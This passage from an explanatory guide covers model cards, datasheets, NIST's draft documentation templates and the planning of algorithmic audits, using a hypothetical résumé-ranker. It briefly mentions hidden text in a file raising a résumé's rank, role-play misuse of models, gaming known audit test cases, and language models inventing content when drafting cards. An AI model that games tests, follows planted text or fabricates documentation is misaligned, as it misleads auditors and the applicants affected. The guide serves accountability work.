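The entry on factors needs two lists, one of every factor that could plausibly affect performance and one of those the developer tested. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for the smile detector lists race, skin type, camera and lighting as possibly relevant, but gives results only for gender and age because no public set of smiling photographs had labels for the rest. A buyer can compare the two lists to see what still needs testing.

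Results also depend on the decision threshold, the score at which a model's answer changes from no to yes. For a ranker, the equivalent is the cut-off. A model might put most of the qualified people in the top half of a list but order that half almost at random. A good figure for the top half would therefore be of little use to the hiring company, whose recruiters read only the top tenth. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that digital cards include a slider so that readers can see results at their own threshold.

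Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to keep its training data confidential. They still ask for the basic distribution of groups in the data, which would rarely reveal a trade secret.

The part on ethics is the hardest to write well. Developers are prompted to state who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and to record what they could not determine. But the sample card for the smile detector states only that the faces belong to public figures and that the developers inferred nothing new about them. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) suggests that published cards often lack ethical detail because the original proposal treated ethics vaguely and put it near the end. That is plausible, given how little the proposal's own sample card includes on ethics.

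### Why results are split by group

Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card shows what an overall score can hide. It describes a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. They tested it on artificial sentences made by putting different words for groups of people into the same templates. With real comments, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was reacting to abuse or to the group's name, because comments about some groups contain more abuse.

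Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across the groups. Someone still using version 1 who read the card for version 5 would have missed a serious fault, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

Results for single groups can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976, claiming that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that it could not have done so, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

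The same thing could happen at the hiring company. Suppose half of each group is under forty, and the ranker produces this shortlist:

| | Under forty | Forty or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 3,000 (6.7%) | 400 of 3,000 (13.3%) | 600 of 6,000 (10%) |
| Group B | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |
| Both groups | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

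Groups A and B have the same selection rate, and so do younger and older applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.00 in both comparisons. Yet older people in group B reach the shortlist at a third of the rate of younger people in the same group. A card that gave results only by group and by age separately would make this ranker look fair.

Testing combinations of demographic traits takes a lot of data. If a vendor splits 2,000 test résumés by two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups, it gets 30 groups of about 67 résumés each. If one group scores 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 88%. Without margins of error, readers may mistake chance differences between such small groups for real ones.

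The vendor also has to know which group each person belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels people chose for themselves, or stating clearly that the labels are based on how others perceived those people. If the vendor guessed applicants' sex from their first names, it should say so in the card.

### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

A *datasheet* describes a dataset instead of a model. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), datasheets and the similar *data cards* cover a dataset's characteristics, purpose, collection and processing. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that datasheets are meant for both the creators and the users of a dataset.

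IBM's *FactSheets* cover the whole AI system. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains that they do so because a software developer who uses an AI service may never handle the models or datasets behind it, and because the service may combine several of each. Of the three documentation schemes that Puhlfürß and colleagues compared, only FactSheets included a question about how the developer keeps the system accurate over time.

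*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system cards of frontier developers, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4o, as a more comprehensive stage in the development of model cards. But a system card may contain nothing about how a résumé ranker built on the model treats older women.

| Document | What it describes | When to ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | You will train or test a model on the data, or suspect that the data caused a fault |
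| Model card | A trained model | You are choosing between models or building one into your own product |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | You are buying a finished service |
| System card | A frontier model or product at release | Your supplier has built its product on that model |

The hiring company is buying a finished product, so a FactSheet would suit it best. If the vendor has only a model card, the company has to find out about the rest of the system on its own.

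### NIST's draft standard

NIST is trying to make such documents more uniform. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. NIST calls this guidance a "zero draft", meaning a proposal it will hand to a standards body.

The model template has eight fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. NIST requires only the first, which must contain enough information to identify the model. A vendor could therefore meet the basic template's requirements with little more than a name and version number.

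The draft also includes a fuller default profile, which recommends entries on intended use and evaluation but makes results by group and margins of error optional. A buyer who hears that a card "conforms to the NIST template" would therefore not know whether the vendor had tested the model on women.

The templates are flexible because they have to suit every kind of model and dataset. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a privacy policy matters for medical data but hardly for pictures of stars. Anybody may write a stricter profile for a particular use. An employers' association, for example, could write one for hiring that required results to be reported by group. A vendor that claims conformity must state whether it means the basic template or a particular profile, and a buyer should ask which.

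The draft leaves out documentation of whole systems. It defines a model as only the architecture and parameters, so it doesn't cover the program that extracts text from résumés. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the centre asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when it commented on NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier stage of the draft. Amironesei and Dunietz reply, in effect, that there is too little established practice to standardise. That may be true, but buyers still have no template for documenting the part of the product where many faults occur.

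BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked NIST to protect proprietary information and adopt a tiered approach to transparency. The draft tells developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents. It also notes that public documents will usually contain less than those for customers, so a buyer should ask for the customer version.

NIST released the draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. It will submit the next revision, which it describes as "possibly final", to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. INCITS/AI may then propose it to the international subcommittee. The text could change at each stage, and any resulting standard would be voluntary.

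### Reading the vendor's card

The vendor of the résumé ranker has filled in all nine parts. The right-hand column contains the compliance manager's notes.

| Part | The vendor's entry | Does it cover the company's use? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | "Version 3.2, March 2026. Built on a licensed language model" | Partly. It does not name the language model or the text extractor |
| Intended use | "Helps recruiters decide which office-job résumés to read first" | **No.** The company would leave 9,000 résumés unread |
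| Factors | "Sex and occupation" | Partly. It omits age, disability, layout and foreign qualifications |
| Metrics | "Job-fit accuracy: share of résumé-advertisement pairs classified correctly" | **No.** The company needs to tell good office applicants from poor ones |
| Evaluation data | "4,000 pairs in plain text" | **No.** Applicants upload files, which the extractor can misread |
| Training data | "Past hiring decisions of 40 employers (confidential)" | Unclear. The employers may have been prejudiced or filling different jobs |
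| Quantitative analyses | "94% overall (93% to 95%). Men 95%, women 93%" | **No.** It does not show who reaches the top tenth |
| Ethical considerations | "We remove names before ranking" | Partly. Other details can reveal sex or ethnicity |
| Caveats and recommendations | "Customers should monitor results" | Partly. It does not explain what to monitor |

The mismatch in intended use is serious even if every entry is true. A good applicant whom the ranker places 5,000th has to wait if recruiters eventually read every résumé, but loses the chance altogether under the company's cut-off. A company that goes beyond a tool's intended use may also bear more of the liability, as the Colorado act illustrates.

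The seemingly reassuring results for men and women may show only that the ranker distinguishes between occupations about equally well for both sexes. It could still rank female accountants below equally good male ones.

The compliance manager sends these questions to the vendor:

1. For a single office job, what share of men and of women did version 3.2 place in the top tenth? Please also give the results by age, by sex and age together, and the number of people in each group.
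2. Which language model, text extractor and other components does the product use, and who supplies them?
3. Do you support using the ranker with a cut-off below which nobody reads the résumés? If so, will you add this to the intended use?
4. How does the complete product rank scanned and two-column résumés?
5. Which jobs were the 40 employers filling, and what was the mix of sex, age and foreign qualifications in their records?
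6. Did you run every test on version 3.2, or do some results come from earlier versions?

The chief operating officer made the trial conditional on receiving the results by group and the list of components, so a refusal to provide either would end it. The vendor may reasonably want a confidentiality agreement before it answers the question about employers. If it answers "no" to the question about the cut-off, the company has to change its process or look for another product.

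### The company's supplement

Even perfect answers would not describe the company's own cut-off, recruiters and applicants. The company therefore writes a supplement to the card. Amironesei and Dunietz advise against leaving documentation to one person, and here the head of recruitment knows how recruiters work while the compliance manager has the test results. They write:

> *Supplement to the vendor's card for version 3.2*
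>
> If we approve the ranker, it will determine which 1,000 of our 10,000 yearly applicants for office jobs have their résumés read by a recruiter. We will not use it for other jobs, pay or promotion. Two recruiters judged 200 résumés from a trial shortlist and found 80% qualified on paper (74% to 85%), so we have not yet shown that the ranker meets our tolerance of 75%. We do not have an impact ratio yet. The text extractor misreads about 20 résumés a year. Recruiters must recheck unusual layouts, and we expect them to miss about five of the 20. We do not know how well the people we reject would have done the job, or how the ranker treats applicants with disabilities. The compliance manager can suspend the ranker, in which case recruiters will read every résumé. This supplement applies only to version 3.2 with a shortlist of 1,000. If either changes, we must review the supplement before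 we continue using the ranker.

The last paragraph matters because documents like this tend to stay in use after the facts in them have changed. If the head of recruitment halved the shortlist during a busy month, the 80% figure would describe a process the company no longer used.

The supplement is short enough for a recruiter to read in two minutes. The full test records belong in a separate file, where an auditor can find them.

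### Cards drafted by language models

Writing a card takes time, and developers can increasingly ask a language model to do it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 48 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

In one experiment, a language model rearranged existing cards under standard headings. It kept a median of 94% of the information, but only 48% in the worst case. It also invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 subsections. These mistakes were most common under intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. The model tended to list researchers, businesses and educators as intended users when the developer had never mentioned them. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section.

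In the other experiment, Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards and had a language model write new ones from each model's files and research papers. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 new cards, and one to three faulty subsections in each of the others. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Sometimes the sources disagreed. For one speech-recognition model, the new card listed a technical setting as 80, the value in the research paper, but the model's configuration file gave 128.

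These figures are less certain than they look, because language models did the marking. One of the two main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the cards. The judges saw only the files that each card cited, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand. People did check a similar jury in the rearranging experiment, and they rejected 10 of the 38 faults it reported. The 48 models were also popular and had long, detailed cards, so a language model would probably do worse with a small vendor's scattered notes.

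In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues had ten language models draft cards from research papers alone, then compared the drafts with 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. The best model scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of its model cards, but left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Giving it more source material barely helped, which suggests that it left out information it had already been given. On average, the ten models filled in most of the basic model details but fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance.

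This test also relied heavily on language models. They wrote the reference cards, although people assessed a sample of 100. The best performer had selected the evidence for those cards, which may have given it an advantage.

Newer models have surpassed those used in both studies and probably make fewer copying errors. But they cannot supply results for a test that nobody ran. In Toma and colleagues' experiment, 41 of the 48 new cards had no results for combinations of groups. If a model fills such a gap with a plausible sentence, it makes the card worse.

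Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review. The reviewer should compare every number with the original test report and check that the report covers the same version of the model. Claims about safeguards need particular care, because a language model can easily write "we regularly test for bias" for a company that has never done so.

Somebody with authority at the vendor should also approve each line of the intended use. If a language model adds "staffing agencies" or "automated screening" to the list of uses, customers may reasonably rely on it, and the vendor may be liable for a use that nobody there considered.

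## What published model cards leave out

The résumé vendor filled in all nine parts of its model card, but the hiring company could not learn from it who would reach the shortlist. Surveys of published cards suggest that such gaps are common. Developers usually describe how they built a model and what it does well, but are more likely to leave out where it fails.

### Hugging Face in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 had cards, but these models received 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords to work out which parts its author had filled in.

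| Part | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The most popular models had fuller cards, but more than half of those cards still had no section on limitations. Developers who reported test results tended to give overall scores instead of results by group. Among the top 100 models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not meant for production use. Such a disclaimer may help the developer in a dispute, but users learn little from it about when the model goes wrong.

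Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of similar models they had left alone. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the three weeks for the smaller batch included the same holiday. The experiment therefore gives developers only a weak commercial reason to write better cards, and it does not show whether anybody used the models more safely.

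### Later surveys

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65% addressed safety tests and about 60% addressed bias, but often only superficially. Liang and colleagues' much lower rates for 2022 are not comparable, because their sample included every card on the site.

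The 100 cards used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, so a buyer who searches only for "intended use" will miss much of it.

Mamirov and colleagues then built a program to score the public documents for 50 models, including those of frontier developers. It searched the web for evidence on each topic, and three language models voted on how complete the evidence was. Safety topics carried the most weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, false statements and child safety. Each was worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148, 124 and 116 of the 200 possible points, respectively.

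Puhlfürß and colleagues compared model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines. They read ten cards closely, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were trending in early 2025. Together, the praised cards touched on 13 of the requirements and the trending ones on 11. All ten described training or testing, but none explained how users could understand the model's predictions, and only one reported on an audit. Some of the requirements seem a poor fit for a model card, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, which the deployer is usually better placed to do than the model's developer.

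*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cards of popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Cards for the top tenth of models by downloads had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom four-fifths, and contained more code examples and links. This doesn't prove that longer cards attract users, because developers may also take more trouble over models they expect to succeed. The main analysis also didn't measure whether cards covered limitations or risks. In a keyword check of 18 popular cards, Wu and colleagues found such content in 12, while 17 had code examples.

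### The largest developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the model, the resources behind it, and its use after release. The assessment drew on websites, technical reports and answers from the companies as well as model cards. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

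Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. They also added new companies, some of which scored badly, and only 7 companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

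Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four met the index's standard for testing risks before release and reporting the results at release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that this overlap had raised the scores.

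xAI's results show how much depends on the questions. It scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* and 14% in the index, although both appeared in December 2025. The index covered Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. The index also has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources, while the *Atlas* gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks. A vendor that quotes a "transparency score" should therefore say who awarded it and for what.

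### What surveys count as present

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-related content. But the study identified this content by keywords, and those for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include "capabilities", so a card that praised a model's "excellent coding capabilities" would apparently have been counted as addressing those risks. The true share of cards with useful safety information is probably well below 75%, although some developers put this information in a separate report.

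The other surveys have different blind spots.

| Survey | What counted as present | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A keyword for that part of the card | "Limitations: none known" |
| Chae and colleagues | A keyword linked to safety | "Excellent coding capabilities" |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | A passage on the topic, in a researcher's judgement | A brief note on risk with no real assessment |
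| Mamirov and colleagues | Enough detail, in the judgement of people or language models | A detailed account of a badly designed test |
| Wan and colleagues | A disclosure that answers the indicator's question | A clear answer that is wrong |

None of these teams repeated the developers' tests. Their figures are better evidence of what cards lack than of whether the rest is true.

A model card can describe training data accurately and still omit the most important fact about it. Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) gives the example of a model trained on data from LAION, a public collection of captioned images. A 2023 study had found child sexual abuse material in one of LAION's datasets. The model's card described the data as "uncurated" but did not mention the finding, and the model had more than a million downloads in September 2024. A survey of model cards would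 probably have counted this one as covering the limits of its training data.

### Open-weight models after release

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer usually cannot see who uses it, and cannot recall the copies. Other people publish modified versions, sometimes with the original card, even though the model's behaviour may have changed.

Chae and colleagues argue that current cards do not give these later developers and users what they need. One gap is the model's heritage, such as training on another model's output, which cards rarely disclose in a standard way. Suppose the résumé vendor builds its ranker on an open-weight model whose developer trained it partly on answers from a third company's model. If that company's model undervalued foreign qualifications, the ranker may too, and the vendor would not know where the fault came from.

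Users also need to know how the developer trained the model to behave safely, including whether people or another AI model judged its answers. They need to know what happened when testers tried to misuse it, for example by presenting a harmful request as role-play or building up to it over several messages. Many developers write only that the model may produce harmful content, which is true of almost any language model.

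A card can warn against a use, but to forbid it a developer needs an *acceptable use policy*, which lists prohibited uses, and a licence that makes the policy binding. Only 21.2% of the 500 models had such a policy in their cards or licences. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but the cards do not refer to it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use them for almost anything. Somebody who read both the card and the licence could reasonably conclude that there were no special restrictions.

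Chae and colleagues propose three changes:

- a *safety card* on the model's heritage, its safety training, its behaviour under attempted misuse, and its known failures
- standard acceptable use policies
- a version of the Apache licence rewritten for AI models, with the use policy attached

Anybody who modified a model would have to test it again and update the safety card. Benchmark scores would be optional.

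The safety card is the most convincing of the three because an honest company can use information about a model's heritage even without enforcement. A licence mainly restrains people who respect it or fear a lawsuit, and developers often cannot detect violations, as Chae and colleagues accept. They suggest that hosting sites could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, but this would not delete the copies people already have. They also leave open how to measure whether their package reduces misuse, so they have better evidence for the problem than for the solution.

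### Cost, trade secrets and attackers

Developers have three main reasons to resist fuller disclosure, and the first is the amount of work involved. Writing a card can be quick, as the 40-minute cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment show, but the tests behind a good safety card take much longer. If a developer spends 100 hours testing a model and 500 companies build on it, the work comes to 12 minutes per company and may save each of them from running the same tests. But the developer does all 100 hours of work and may get little in return.

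Critics also point out that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often inform nobody. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is true of engineers who modify models, but less true of a compliance manager at a company buying recruitment software. Chae and colleagues' own template runs to several pages of tick boxes, and a reader could easily miss an important one.

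Trade secrecy justifies withholding some facts more than others. A rival could learn something from a list of data sources or a detailed training method, but much less from a statement that the model ranks older women too low. The heritage section is a harder case, because a developer that had trained its model on a competitor's outputs might not want to admit it. Still, IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial company can disclose a great deal. The three highest scorers all sell to other businesses, although one company told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency did not suit such firms.

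The third concern is that disclosure could help attackers. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe companies can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security. This concern is stronger for Chae and colleagues' template, which asks for the most effective way to bypass a model's safeguards. A developer could instead report the general type of attack and how often it succeeded. Keeping the method secret also does less to protect an open-weight model, since attackers can download it and experiment for as long as they like.

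### Why limits and safety go missing

Test scores help to sell a model, but a published list of its failures may put customers off and, as Wan and colleagues note, could expose the company to lawsuits. Developers facing copyright claims have a similar reason to say little about their training data. These pressures do not fully explain the gaps, because IBM and Midjourney disclosed very different amounts in the same year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that each company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives.

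Effort probably matters as well. A developer knows the training settings by the time it finishes a model, but has to run extra tests to discover most of the model's limits. Liang and colleagues' survey found few sections on environmental impact, and software had written 542 of those 639 automatically, which fits this explanation. Mamirov and colleagues add that in larger companies, the engineers, safety staff and communications team may each hold part of the information without anyone combining it.

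Users may not be asking for this information either. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards with more code, but among the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, downloads were almost unrelated to the number of safety-related keywords. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that people reward developers more for instructions on running a model than for warnings about when not to use it.

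There is also little enforcement. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards don't go through peer review, where reviewers can send back a scientific paper that omits its weaknesses. Disclosure laws now require some documentation, but many models fall outside them.

Some developers leave out harms because they don't know how people use their models. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the index, said they lacked usage information from the businesses that deploy their models. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test it for every job in every industry, but it can write "we have not tested this model for hiring", which would be more useful to the résumé vendor than saying nothing.

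### Telling an informative card from an empty one

A reader can check most of the following in under an hour.

1. **Look for bad news.** Find at least one specific result that makes the model look worse. If there is none, the developer either did not look for faults or did not report them.
2. **Change the name.** Imagine the limitations section in the card of a competing product. "May reflect biases in its training data" would fit any of them. "Ranks two-column résumés too low" would not.
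3. **Trace one safety claim to a test.** The developer should say what it tested, on how many cases, on which version, and what happened. "We take bias seriously" fails at the first step.
4. **Look for what nobody tested.** A developer that lists untested groups, languages or uses has at least thought about them.
5. **Follow the model upstream.** Check whether the card names the base model and any other model that supplied training examples or feedback. Then read their cards too, because the faults may have started there.
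6. **Search by subject.** Try "risk", "bias", "warning" and "not suitable", and open any linked report, before deciding that something is missing.
7. **Try to reproduce one claim.** If the vendor says that version 3.2 reads two-column résumés correctly, the hiring company can put 20 ordinary résumés into two columns and see whether their ranks change. If several fall sharply, it should stop relying on the vendor's other claims until it has checked them.
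8. **Name a decision that the card would change.** After reading a good card, the company might recheck certain files, exclude a job category or refuse the product. If it would do the same whatever the card contained, it needs better information from the vendor.

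## Planning and carrying out an algorithmic audit

The hiring company still has no impact ratio for its résumé ranker, and the vendor's model card lacks the figures needed to calculate one. The company decides to commission an audit before using the ranker on real applicants.

Before an audit of the ranker begins, the company has to decide what the auditor will examine, who the auditor will be, which criteria apply and how much access to allow. Each choice limits the others. For example, an outside auditor who can only submit résumés and see the resulting ranks cannot find out how the vendor handles complaints.

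### What to examine

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three layers for language models that one company trains and many others adapt. The approach fits the ranker, because the vendor built it on a licensed language model.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | A question in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Documents, premises and staff | Does anybody at the developer have to act on reported faults? |
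| Model | The language model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness, and its training data | The model and its training data | Does the model invent facts when it summarises a document? |
| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people | Usually inputs, outputs and public documents | Who reaches the shortlist? |

Testing for discrimination mostly belongs at the application layer, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the local law. A language model on its own produces no shortlist, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio for it. But auditors at one layer should use findings from the others. If a model audit shows that the language model performs poorly on Spanish job titles, whoever audits the ranker should check what the vendor did about it.

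The hiring company cannot make the language model's developer let auditors into its offices, but it can ask the vendor for any audit reports the developer has released and commission its own application audit.

Mökander and colleagues split application audits into two parts. In a *functionality audit*, the auditor checks whether the application's purpose is lawful and fits the underlying model's intended use. In an *impact audit*, the auditor ignores the purpose and examines only the application's effects on people. The company's auditor can also apply the functionality check to the vendor's product, and could report the mismatch between the vendor's intended use and the company's planned cut-off at the start of the audit, without running the software.

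### Who examines it

In a *first-party audit*, an organisation audits itself. In a *second-party audit*, a customer or contractor with a stake in the result audits the organisation, and in a *third-party audit*, an independent outsider does. The vendor's staff could audit the ranker, the hiring company could audit it as a customer, or either could hire an outsider.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* argues for internal audits. Internal auditors can see training data and earlier versions of the system, talk to the engineers, and find faults before release. External auditors tend to start after release, when the system may already have harmed people. However, internal auditors share their employer's interest in the result, and may have to report a serious fault a week before launch to the person who sets their pay. The paper acknowledges that they will find it hard to stay objective.

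A customer has more reason to look for faults, at least until it commits to the purchase. But it will see little of how the product works unless the contract entitles it to.

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a practical test of independence. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, the auditor must meet three conditions:

- no involvement, past or present, in using, developing or distributing the tool
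- no employment by the employer, employment agency or vendor at any point during the audit
- no direct financial interest, and no material indirect one, in any of them

In practice, the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A buyer could reasonably ask how often the auditor has reported unfavourable findings about a client.

If the hiring company recruits in Manhattan, it needs an outside auditor to do the bias calculation. The compliance manager can do the rest of the audit, such as checking whether recruiters really recheck unusual layouts. Recruiters would probably be more careful than usual during an outsider's two-day visit.

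### Which criteria apply

An audit criterion is useful only if the system could fail it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* cites a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published principles for ethical AI, and notes that critics find such principles vague. It suggests that auditors use a company's own principles until better standards exist. This can work only after someone has turned a principle such as "we value fairness" into something an auditor can check.

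The hiring company gives its auditors five criteria:

- The impact ratio is at least 0.80 at the planned cut-off.
- At least 75% of shortlisted applicants are qualified on paper.
- The planned use falls within the vendor's stated intended use.
- The vendor removes names before ranking, as its card claims.
- Recruiters recheck every résumé with an unusual layout.

For each of these, an auditor can report that the company or vendor met it, did not meet it, or supplied too little evidence to tell. The company should avoid also asking the auditor to check that the system is fair in every other way. Mökander and colleagues point out that measures of the same concept, such as fairness, can conflict, so no system can satisfy them all.

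### How much access to give

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The right-hand column gives an example of what an auditor might learn about the ranker from each.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | A résumé falls 3,000 places when its text is in two columns |
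| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Hundreds of applicants near the cut-off have almost identical scores |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, and the ability to train it further | The model can still infer an applicant's sex after the vendor removes the name |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | The employers whose decisions trained the model hired few women over forty |

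Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough for an audit. Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess where the faults are, and testing 500 résumés without finding a problem does not rule one out. Auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. When the two-column résumé falls 3,000 places, they cannot tell whether the text extractor scrambled it or the model scored it wrongly. And a developer that knows the test cases in advance can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

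With access to a model's internals, auditors can look for evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor could train a simple program to guess applicants' sex from the numbers inside the ranker's model. If the program does no better than chance, the ranker is probably not relying on sex. If it guesses well, the ranker may or may not be relying on sex, because a model can contain information without using it. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

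*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Querying a system produces evidence about the system itself, rather than about what the writer of a document believed. Queries also work whatever the system's internal design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since neither recommends doing without queries, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need deeper access.

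For the hiring company, how much access the auditor needs depends on the question. To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor needs only the applicants' files, their ranks and their group records. To find out why the ratio is low, the auditor will probably need the extracted text and some facts about the training data. Full access to the model matters more for a frontier model, where further training might bring out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions do not reveal.

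Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- *Technical:* The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets auditors run tests remotely. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one.
- *Physical:* Auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
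- *Legal:* Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them, as financial auditors do.

Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that a developer's own employees pose. This seems plausible, as employees can take what they know to a competitor. But the technical safeguards are incomplete, because some combinations of internal numbers could let an auditor reconstruct the model. A small vendor may also be unable to afford a secure room. Developers also have a motive for refusing that no safeguard removes, because a thorough audit may reveal that the product is poor.

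When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the known outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on queries and limited documentation. The hiring company asks its vendor for more access than that, but not for the model's parameters. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor will see the extracted text, the vendor's own test results and a summary of the training data. The auditor should also run some tests through an ordinary customer account, in case the vendor has prepared a special version for the audit.

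### The five stages of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* sets out SMACTR, a procedure for first-party audits named after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact (document) collection, testing and reflection. The procedure is for developers, but a deployer can adapt it.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and who it might harm | Ethical review; social impact assessment | Is it acceptable to reject 9,000 people unread? |
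| Mapping | Find out who does what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; system overview; interview findings | Recruiters admit that they skip rechecks on Mondays |
| Artifact collection | Gather existing documents and note any gaps | Checklist; model cards; datasheets | The vendor has no datasheet for its training data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and compare the results with the criteria | Test results; risk chart | Hidden text in a file raises its rank |
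| Reflection | Decide what the results mean and what has to change | Updated risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report | The vendor must repair the text extractor before a trial |

The auditors do little work on the system itself during scoping. The paper uses two invented projects to show why this stage matters: a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. If the booth fails, some customers leave annoyed or feel excluded, but if the screening tool fails, a family may be separated without cause or a child may die. At the end of the audit, the booth's developers might train the model on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger opt-in, while the screening project might be stalled or cancelled.

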